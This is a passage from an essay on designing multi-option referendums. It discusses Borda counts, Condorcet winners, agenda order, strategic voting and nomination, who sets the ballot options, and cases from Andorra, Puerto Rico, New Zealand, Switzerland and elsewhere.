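Peter Emerson, director of the de Borda Institute in Belfast, has long campaigned for points-count referendums, sometimes called "preferendums". Emerson (2018) proposed one on Brexit, whose options included remaining in the European Union and leaving under a deal based on the British government's Chequers plan. In *My Word! ‘Preferendum’… et Maintenant le Préférendum* (2023), Emerson notes that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had also recommended allowing more than two options in constitutional referendums.

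Emerson's central argument in *democracy is for everybody not just a majority* (2026) is that politics requires compromise, so the ballot should let people express one. The winner of a points count has the highest average rank, and Emerson argues that an average reflects everyone's preferences, while a majority vote can leave out those of the losing side.

Emerson recommends a modified Borda count, which gives voters a reason to rank every option. Someone who ranks all three gives them three, two and one points, but someone who ranks only one gives it a single point. Suppose the 40 high spenders rank only P. If P still received three points from each of them and the other options received none, P would beat M by 193 to 145. Under the modified rule, each of them gives P only one point, so M wins by 145 to 113. The high spenders gain nothing by refusing to rank the compromise.

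The main objection is that a points count can override a majority. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60 of 100 voters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with 140 points to A's 120.

Emerson would not regard this as a defect, and recommends the modified count in *DEMOCRACY IS FOR EVERYBODY, NOT JUST A/THE MAJORITY* because it is "guaranteed to be non-majoritarian". In the example, 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. If those 40 find A intolerable and the other 60 would be almost as happy with B as with A, B may well be the better choice.

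But the rankings do not show how strongly people feel, or whether they voted honestly. If the 40 really rank the options B, A, C, then A should win by 160 points to 140. They can make B win if at least 21 of them falsely put C above A. They take little risk, because C has too few supporters to win. A minority can therefore defeat the option that most people like best by ranking an option that hardly anyone wants above it. This is a serious weakness in a binding referendum, where losing voters need to accept that the result was fair.

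Such results are unusual. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4 percent of cases. Levin and Nalebuff applied nine methods to 30 British trade-union elections and found that seven always agreed on the winner. The other two were single-mark voting and the single transferable vote, which works like instant-runoff voting when there is one winner. Both studies used elections, so they do not show what would happen if a proposer could add copies to the ballot.

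To limit the power of the points count to override a majority, Duncan Black suggested electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using Borda points only if there is not. In the example with A, B and C, A would win whatever the other 40 voters did. This safeguard is weaker when the compromise has few first choices, because voters can still create a cycle by ranking it last. In the second town, the 45 high spenders could do this and elect P.

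Another objection, which Village Magazine attributes to the political scientist David Farrell, is that a preferendum favours the status quo. This is plausible when the status quo lies between two opposed reforms, because supporters of each may rank it second. But in the town, the fallback is at one end of the line and gets the fewest points. So whether a points count favours the status quo depends on the other options on the ballot.

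### One yes/no vote at a time

A town can also compare three budgets without ranked ballots by holding a series of two-way votes. Parliaments often do this. In an amendment procedure, two options compete first and the winner faces the third. In a successive procedure, members vote on one option at a time and stop when one gets a majority.

If the town compares P with F first and everyone votes honestly, P wins by 53 to 47 and then loses to M by 60 to 40. M would also win an honest vote in any other order, because it beats both rivals. But if F faces M first, 16 high spenders can vote dishonestly for F, their least favourite option, and eliminate M by 51 to 49. P then beats F. A proposer who expects her supporters to coordinate would choose this order.

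The low spenders can stop her by voting for M in the first round, but only if they realise that F would lose to P. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) shows that the order makes no difference if there is a Condorcet winner and all voters know one another's preferences and reason backwards from the last vote. Without a Condorcet winner, the order can decide the result. A proposer can then choose from at least as many outcomes under the successive procedure as under the amendment procedure, and sometimes more.

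National electorates seldom know enough to reason this way. Kleiner and Moldovanu, in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, look for procedures under which honest voting is safe whatever voters believe about one another. They assume that preferences are single-peaked and identify two conditions:

- Each vote must divide the remaining options into groups without gaps. A vote that keeps F and P together but separates M from them breaks this condition.
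- Moving further in one direction must never require a smaller majority than the previous step in that direction. A simple majority at every stage meets this condition.

In practice, the first condition means voting on the extremes before the middle. Suppose the town votes on P first and then, if P fails, chooses between M and F. A voter who likes M best but prefers P to F can reject P without helping F win. That vote decides the first round only if about half the other voters support P, and those voters also prefer M to F, so M will win the second round.

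The opposite order can defeat M. If the town votes on M first and people say yes only to their favourite budget, M gets 25 votes and fails, and P then beats F. Kleiner and Moldovanu give the choice of a capital for reunified Germany as a real example of the successive procedure going wrong. Parliament considered four options, some of which divided the institutions between two cities, and Bonn lost although it was probably the Condorcet winner.

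Some parliaments try to prevent this by putting extreme options first. The rules of the Bundesrat, Germany's second chamber, require the first vote to be on the "farthest-reaching proposal", judged by its distance from the status quo. The United States Congress first compares a bill with its amendment, then puts the winner against the status quo. This order can break the first condition when the status quo is at one end of the line. Suppose P is 8.1, which would lose to F. Low spenders could vote for P over M in the first round because they know P will lose in the second.

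A rule about extremes is harder to apply when people disagree about which options are extreme, and whoever decides may influence the result. The rule also requires preferences to be at least roughly single-peaked, which was probably not true of the preferences of Australian republicans who preferred the Queen to a president appointed by parliament.

*Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) describes a procedure that picks a new proposer at random in each round. The new proposal competes with the previous winner, and only the last winner takes effect. Proposers who know roughly what others want have a reason to offer the median voter's favourite early on, because the next proposer might come from the opposite extreme. Once that option wins a round, no later proposal can beat it. In the model, honest voting is always a voter's best strategy, and six rounds produce the median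 voter's favourite at least 96.8 percent of the time.

That procedure suits a committee or citizens' assembly better than a national referendum. In the model, everyone votes in every round, but turnout in Oregon changed between votes on the same school budget. If low spenders stay home for the last round, a new proposer may still be able to replace M.

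## Who decides which options appear, and how can that power be limited?

In the town of 100 voters, M wins a pairwise count only because it is on the ballot, and a proposer who wants P has no reason to include M.

Adding options doesn't solve this if the same proposer picks them. Wagenaar found 106 referendums with three or more options, held by countries and dependent territories between 1848 and 2019. About two thirds offered three options, and a fifth offered four. Twenty-eight were New Zealand's regular votes on alcohol, which skew the totals towards that country's practice.

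In about three quarters of these referendums, voters could mark only one option. Only about one in seven of those provided for a run-off if no option won more than half the votes. Without a run-off, the option with the most votes may win without a majority, as in Sweden in 1980, or there may be no winner if the rules require a majority. Where the rules required a majority or more, more than half of the results were invalid.

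### When the option people want is missing

In 1962 Singapore's voters could choose among several ways of uniting with Malaysia, but they could not vote against uniting. According to Wagenaar, the government had already decided to unite. Leaving an option off the ballot is reasonable when the government cannot carry it out, as when other countries refuse to reopen a treaty. But Singapore's government had ruled out the missing option itself. If that justified the omission, any proposer could remove a rival option by announcing a decision against it.

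Puerto Rico has voted several times on its relationship with the United States. The 1998 ballot left out the existing arrangement, known as commonwealth, but included "none of the above", which won with 50.3 percent. Wagenaar attributes this result to anger about the missing option. "None of the above" let voters reject the whole list, which none of the options listed on Singapore's ballot did. But like a no vote, it grouped together people who may have wanted different things.

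In 2017 Puerto Rico's electoral commission, influenced by a governing party that favoured statehood, planned a referendum that offered only statehood and a choice combining independence with free association. The United States government objected, and the commission added the current status as a third option. Many people who wanted an improved version of that status still had no option to vote for, and they boycotted the referendum. Turnout was 23 percent, compared with 78 percent in 2012. Statehood won easily among those who voted, but the result gives little evidence of what non-voters wanted.

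Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power had a similar gap, although several parties wrote the options. The first option, to continue the existing energy law, got 18.9 percent. The second, which added renewable energy provisions to that law, got 39.1 percent. The third, a more active phase-out, got 38.7 percent. None would have kept nuclear power in the long term, so voters who wanted to keep it could choose only how the country would give it up. The totals don't show how many such voters there were.

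Leaving the status quo off the ballot does less harm if voters can choose it in a later vote. In 2015 New Zealanders ranked five new flags, and in a second vote the winner lost to the existing flag. Someone who preferred only one of the new designs to the old flag could safely support it in the first vote, because they could still vote for the old flag if another design won. People who wanted no change could also try to use the first vote to pick the weakest opponent for the old flag, if they could agree on which design that was.

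### Majorities for change that changed nothing

Even when the ballot includes the option people want, similar options can divide its support. Wagenaar describes three votes in which more than half the voters chose some kind of change, but the old rule stayed in place.

| Vote | Bigger change | Smaller change | Any change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra 1982, proportional elections | 24.0% | 43.3% | 67.3% | 32.8% |
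| Virgin Islands 1978, death penalty | 41.5% | 13.8% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Cook Islands 1994, shorter parliaments | – | – | 58.2% | 41.8% |

Voters in Andorra could choose proportional representation in all elections, proportional representation in local elections only, or no change. The local-only option got the most votes but failed because it needed more than half. Suppose the people who wanted proportional representation in all elections preferred local reform to no change, and the people who wanted no change preferred local reform to full reform. Local reform would then have beaten no change by about 67 to 33 and full reform by 76 to 24, so the majority requirement probably blocked a Condorcet winner.

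In the Virgin Islands, the bigger change was the death penalty for every first-degree murder, and the smaller one restricted it to certain cases. Under the same assumptions, the restricted version would have beaten each other option head-to-head (making it the Condorcet winner), but it had the fewest first choices. An instant-runoff count would have eliminated it first, so letting voters rank the options would not have been enough for it to win.

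As with the Swiss counter-proposals, these assumptions may not hold. A supporter of the death penalty could think it unfair to execute some murderers and spare others.

Vote splitting explains less about the Cook Islands, where the two-thirds threshold was enough by itself to block shorter parliamentary terms. Voters could choose terms of three, four or five years, and five was the existing rule. Even if everyone who wanted shorter terms had agreed on one length, they would have had at most 58.2 percent. The government held a yes/no vote on four-year terms in 1999, and the proposal won a majority but again fell short of two thirds. It passed at a third attempt in 2004.

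A second round doesn't prevent vote splitting if it uses the same design. Andorrans chose among six political reforms in 1977. The following year, they could vote for the leading reform, for a merged version of the losing ones, or for neither. "No to both" won with 35.6 percent, against 32.8 and 31.6 percent for the two reforms.

### What should the ballot ask first?

Twelve of the town's 100 voters want M but would rather keep F than pay for P. They support change only if it is M, so the order of the questions matters more to them than to most people. If everyone votes honestly, the same 100 voters can get any of the three budgets.

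| Ballot | Winner |
|---|---|
| One mark each, most marks win | P |
| One mark each, majority needed to replace F | F |
| One mark each, then a run-off between the top two | P |
| "Change or no change?", then "M or P?", with everyone answering both | M |
| The same two questions, but only supporters of change answer the second | P |
| "M or P?", then the winner against F | M |
| Yes or no to M, yes or no to P, then a deciding question | M |

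With one mark each, the 12 can vote for M but cannot show that F is their second choice. A run-off between F and P lets them vote for F, but only after M has been eliminated.

Newfoundland used a run-off in 1948 to choose its future status. In the first round, 44.6 percent voted for "responsible government", meaning a return to self-government, 41.1 percent voted to join Canada, and the rest voted to keep the existing commission government. In the second round, joining Canada won with 52.3 percent. If the same people voted both times and neither finalist lost supporters, more than three quarters of those who had voted for commission government must have chosen Canada. A single round would have given victory to responsible government, even though most voters preferred joining Canada.

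Asking first whether voters want change creates a different problem, because the 12 have to answer before they know whether the change will be M or P. They should vote yes if they expect M and no if they expect P. The first question passes either way, with 65 votes or 53. The result depends on who may answer the second question. If everyone may, the 35 low spenders choose M as the smaller increase, and M wins by 60 to 40. If only people who voted for change may answer, the low spenders are excluded, and P wins by 40 to 25. The 12 may foresee this and vote no, but P still wins, which is the same result as in the original hostage-style vote.

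Seattle asked its voters two such questions in November 2022. A citizens' petition had proposed approval voting for the city's primary elections, and the city council had added a ranked ballot as an alternative. On the first question, about 51 percent voted to adopt one of the two changes. On the second, which people could answer even if they opposed both, about three quarters chose the ranked ballot, so it passed. But a resident who liked approval voting and preferred the old method to a ranked ballot had to guess which change would win before answering the first question. If one in forty of those who voted for change felt this way, and no one who voted against change preferred the ranked ballot to the old method, the ranked ballot would have lost a direct vote against the old method.

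Puerto Rico's 2012 referendum left similar doubts. On the first question, 54 percent voted to change the island's status, and on the second, 61 percent chose statehood. Wagenaar multiplies the two figures to calculate that only 33 percent of voters wanted statehood, and concludes that it would have lost to the status quo. That conclusion depends on two assumptions that the published percentages can't confirm: that nobody who opposed change answered the second question, and that people who chose another kind of change would have preferred the status quo to statehood.

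New Zealand avoided this uncertainty when it reformed its elections. In 1992 it asked voters whether they wanted a new system and which of four they preferred. In 1993 it held a vote between the winner and the existing system, so voters like the town's 12 could judge a specific change. The drawback was that this required a second national vote, at which different people might turn out.

Separate yes/no questions offer the same clarity in a single vote, provided voters can answer each one freely, as they can with the Swiss double yes. The 12 say yes to M and no to P, which is what they think. Slovenia lost this advantage in 1996 when it asked about three electoral systems separately but let each voter approve only one. On one of the questions, about 65 percent of those who answered voted yes, but they made up only 44 percent of everyone who took part. The constitutional court later ruled that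 this proposal had passed, which many people disputed.

The form of the question can also change how much support a proposal seems to have. In the Dutch speed-limit experiment of March 2020, Wagenaar randomly assigned 3,445 people to different ballots. One group could tick any of three limits: 100, 120 and the existing 130 kilometres an hour. Only 48 percent ticked 120, so it would have failed if it needed a majority. A second group voted yes or no on 100 and then on 120, and 83 percent said yes to 120.

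Wagenaar suggests that people dislike approving several options in a list when they cannot say which they prefer. That would explain the low figure, but the high figure may be misleading too. When another group had to choose between 120 and 130, only 68 percent chose 120. About 70 percent of the people who answered separate questions said yes to 100, but a group choosing directly between 100 and 130 split evenly. Some people therefore seem to say yes to a proposal they could live with, even if they don't prefer it to the present rule. A ballot with separate questions should make clear that each option is being compared with the present rule, or it could pass a change that most voters don't prefer to what they have.

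### Giving someone else the right to add an option

Under all these arrangements, the town still depends on whoever puts M on the ballot. Wagenaar and the political scientist Frank Hendriks studied who had written the options in past referendums and identified six patterns. In three, citizens force the vote by collecting signatures, and citizens or politicians can add a rival proposal. In the other three, parliament calls the vote, and the options come from political parties, a body of experts, or a panel that selects from the public's suggestions.

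In the Swiss canton of Bern, citizens can respond to a law passed by parliament with a counter-proposal. In 2010 the canton's parliament passed an energy law that included compulsory energy labels for housing and a levy on electricity. The Swiss People's Party, supported by businesses and homeowners' associations, wrote a version that changed both and paid for renewable energy from the canton's general funds. It collected more than twice the signatures it needed. In 2011, 79 percent of voters approved this version and 32 percent approved parliament's. In an ordinary referendum, opponents could only have rejected the new law and kept the old one. The Dutch campaigners who wanted better privacy safeguards in 2018 had no comparable right to put forward their own version.

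Such a right can also change what the first proposer asks for. Suppose the town uses the Swiss ballot and the proposer offers 7.9. A rival who wants low spending can beat her by offering 2.2, because 2.2 is 2.8 away from the median voter's favourite of 5, while 7.9 is 2.9 away. The median voter gains almost nothing, because the budget is now almost as far below 5 as 7.9 is above it.

But a proposer who expects a counter-proposal won't offer 6, because her rival could then win with 4.1. She wants the largest budget she can get, so she offers 5, which nobody can beat. The threat of a counter-proposal is therefore enough to protect the median voter. This works only if the rival wants a smaller budget than the median voter does and both sides know what voters want. If the only group able to collect the signatures also wants high spending, the threat is much weaker.

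Collecting signatures is easier for organisations with money. Wagenaar (2023), in *Amending and Extending Referendum Ballots*, reports that groups in California have spent as much as $2 million to get an initiative onto the ballot. In Bern, opposition parties started about half the counter-proposals. The political scientist George Tsebelis has suggested requiring fewer signatures for later proposals than for the first. This would help smaller groups and make the first proposer aware that an extreme text is likely to attract competition.

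The rules for winning can cancel the benefit of open competition. Uruguay lets citizens answer one initiative with another, and in 1958 two groups put rival constitutional reforms on the same ballot. Neither won the required support of 35 percent of all eligible voters, counting those who stayed home.

Recent efforts in the United States have focused on protecting citizens' right to propose measures. *To Protect Direct Democracy, Two States Mull a New Approach* (Sabino, 2026) describes ballot measures in Missouri and Montana that would strengthen citizens' initiatives after years of attacks on them. This right breaks the legislature's monopoly on proposals, but it does not by itself put a third option on the ballot, because voters can still only accept or reject the text that other citizens wrote.

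Some states unintentionally come closer to offering voters a choice among several options. In California, Maine and Washington, different groups can place competing initiatives on the same ballot. If two pass and a court finds that they conflict, only the one with more support takes effect. This resembles approval voting with a majority requirement, but voters may not realise that they are choosing between the two.

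### Panels of experts and citizens

Politicians can still shape the list of options after experts make a recommendation. New Zealand's governing National Party had promised a referendum on electoral reform but did not want radical change. A royal commission had recommended mixed member proportional representation, in which a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of the vote. According to Wagenaar, National avoided a direct vote between that system and the existing one. A parliamentary committee added two alternatives, including the one it preferred, and then a fourth system after public comments. Voters still chose the royal commission's system. A longer list can divide reformers only if they don't already agree on what they want.

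The later vote on flags began with a much wider invitation. The public submitted 10,292 designs, but a panel of people of different ages, regions and ethnic groups still had the power to choose among them, and reduced them to four. Critics complained that the four looked alike and resembled the designs that Prime Minister John Key favoured.

A different protection is to have a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, write the proposal. If the assembly has the same median as the electorate, it will propose 5 even if the fallback is zero, because it doesn't want to spend more. The final ballot can then be a simple yes or no. Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum came close to this. A citizens' assembly first discussed the subject and voted on several possible policies, and the public then voted yes or no on a single change.

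A small assembly chosen by lot is more likely than a large one to misrepresent the electorate. The political scientist David Altman has proposed that about 23 people chosen by lot should write a counter-proposal to each initiative. If 40 percent of a large electorate were high spenders, as in the town, they would by chance hold a majority on a panel of 23 about one time in six, but on a panel of 99 only about one time in fifty. Discussion might change members' minds in either direction, and Altman's panel would only add an option, so an unrepresentative draw would do less damage than if the panel wrote the whole ballot.

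Politicians can still control whether the public gets to vote on an assembly's work. In the cases that Wagenaar reviews, parliament had to call the referendum. John Gastil and Robert Richards, who study public deliberation, propose instead that the assembly's text go to a vote unless a majority of legislators block it. Legislators could still block a vote to protect their interests, but they would have to do so openly.

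A panel can also improve an initiative without replacing its authors. Some scholars would let citizens amend the text, but Altman objects that changing it after people have signed betrays the signers. Gastil and Richards avoid this by holding the review before sponsors collect any signatures. Sponsors could pay for a panel to discuss the draft for five days, and if they accepted the panel's changes, they would need far fewer signatures. This gives sponsors a reason to moderate their text, although a rich group could ignore the offer and pay to collect the full number.

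Consulting the public doesn't guarantee that voters will like the options on the ballot. Before Oregon's 1990 advisory vote on school taxes, a legislative committee held eight public hearings where randomly selected residents gave advice. The committee wrote the four plans on the ballot, and none came near a majority.

### One subject at a time

A proposer can also hold voters hostage by putting unrelated proposals in one measure. A measure that combines a popular hospital with a pay rise for councillors may pass because people want the hospital more than they mind the pay rise.

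Many American states limit this power with a single-subject rule. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends a similar rule, "unity of content", in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). Under this rule, the parts of each question must be intrinsically connected, unless the referendum replaces a whole constitution or law. An impartial body should check each question before the vote and may split any that fails this test.

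The exception covers some of the largest packages. Chile's voters had to accept or reject an entire constitution, and the Code would have allowed that. The Code also treats a revision of several chapters as a total revision, so a government with two unrelated changes might escape the rule by adding more changes. The Code justifies the exception on the grounds that a total revision often involves a more complicated procedure, which is a good reason only in countries where it does.

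A single-subject rule doesn't help with the town's budget, because a proposal to spend 7.9 already has only one subject. Dividing a measure can also produce a result nobody wants. Suppose three people vote separately on a pool, a library and a park. One wants only the pool and the library, another only the pool and the park, and the third only the library and the park. Each project wins two to one, so the town builds all three, although every voter wanted exactly two. The projects may be connected by their combined cost, which none of the separate questions covers.

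An impartial check is useful for wording too. In Belgium, local councils can change the questions that citizens submit. Wagenaar reports that in 1999 an initiative in Ghent for free public transport became a question about "better public transport". Few people could object to that, and a yes vote no longer committed the council to making transport free.

### Keeping the present arrangement on the ballot

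The Council of Europe's Code says that in referendums with several options, people should be able to vote for the status quo and a change should need an absolute majority. Singapore's ballot would have failed the first requirement. But together the two requirements can reproduce Andorra's deadlock if each voter may mark only one option. The Code offers ways to avoid this, including separate yes/no questions and ranked ballots, but leaves the choice to national law. A country could therefore follow the Code and still have two popular reforms split the vote, with neither passing.

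Listing the status quo on the ballot can protect people who dislike change, and it can also provide a compromise that nobody had to write. Suppose the town spent 4 last year, but the budget will fall to 2 if voters reject P. An ordinary yes/no vote offers only 7.9 or 2. If the ballot must also include last year's budget, voters gain a third option that a majority prefers to both. This works only if the town can afford to continue as before, and last year's budget might no longer pay for this year's pupils.

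The law can also make the fallback less harmful, as Oregon's safety net did. This limits what the proposer can get even though the ballot still has only two options. It is the simplest protection when voters trust nobody to write a fair list of options. But the legislature has to choose the new fallback and raise it as costs rise.

A vague proposal needs another kind of protection, because voters may not know what they will get if it wins. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission to consider requiring a second referendum when the options finally available were not on the first ballot. Under such a rule, Britain would have voted again once the terms for leaving the European Union were known. The Code calls only for telling voters beforehand what the authorities intend to do after the vote. A second referendum gives the public control over the details,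 but it gives opponents of the first result a reason to make the final terms unattractive.

### How long should the list be?

In Wagenaar's experiment on speed limits, people coped well with a few simple options. When they answered separate questions about 100 and 120 and then chose between the two, fewer than 1 percent contradicted themselves. With three less similar proposals, such as lower limits only at rush hour or only on certain roads, nearly 12 percent contradicted themselves. The order of the options made no statistically significant difference. But speed limits are familiar to anyone who drives, and the participants' answers had no consequences. Three tax codes or three constitutions would be much harder to compare.

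Preparation also takes longer. Officials have to test more questions, explain more options and adapt campaign rules that assume only two sides. They must check that each option is possible, sometimes with another government. In 1982, Guam voted on seven options and, after a run-off, chose to become an American commonwealth, but Congress had to agree and never did. Britain and Canada had agreed to Newfoundland's options before the vote, so the winner could take effect.

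Opening the list also invites people to add options for tactical reasons, which voting theorists call strategic nomination. Suppose 36 voters like M best, 34 like P and 30 like F. If each may mark only one option, M wins. But if P's supporters add a near copy of M and M's voters divide evenly between the two versions, each version gets 18 votes and P wins with 34. An instant-runoff or Borda count would prevent this, although a Borda count would give P's supporters a reason to add an inferior copy of P instead.

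Swiss campaigners used to face the same danger when parliament answered an initiative with a counter-proposal. Voters could not yet say yes to both, so the initiative's sponsors often withdrew it to avoid splitting the vote for reform. This gave the counter-proposal a better chance of passing, but voters never got to choose between the two.

Some limit on the number of options is reasonable. Greece listed 27 in a vote on its head of state in 1862, and many received few votes or none. Wagenaar recommends including only options with realistic support, as identified by surveys, focus groups or citizens' panels. But whoever judges what is realistic has much of the power that the longer ballot was supposed to take from the proposer. Admitting any option that gathers a fixed number of signatures leaves less room for discretion, and it can let the public appeal a panel's choice. New Zealand added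 a fifth flag design to its ballot after 50,000 people signed a petition for it, although the panel had left it out.
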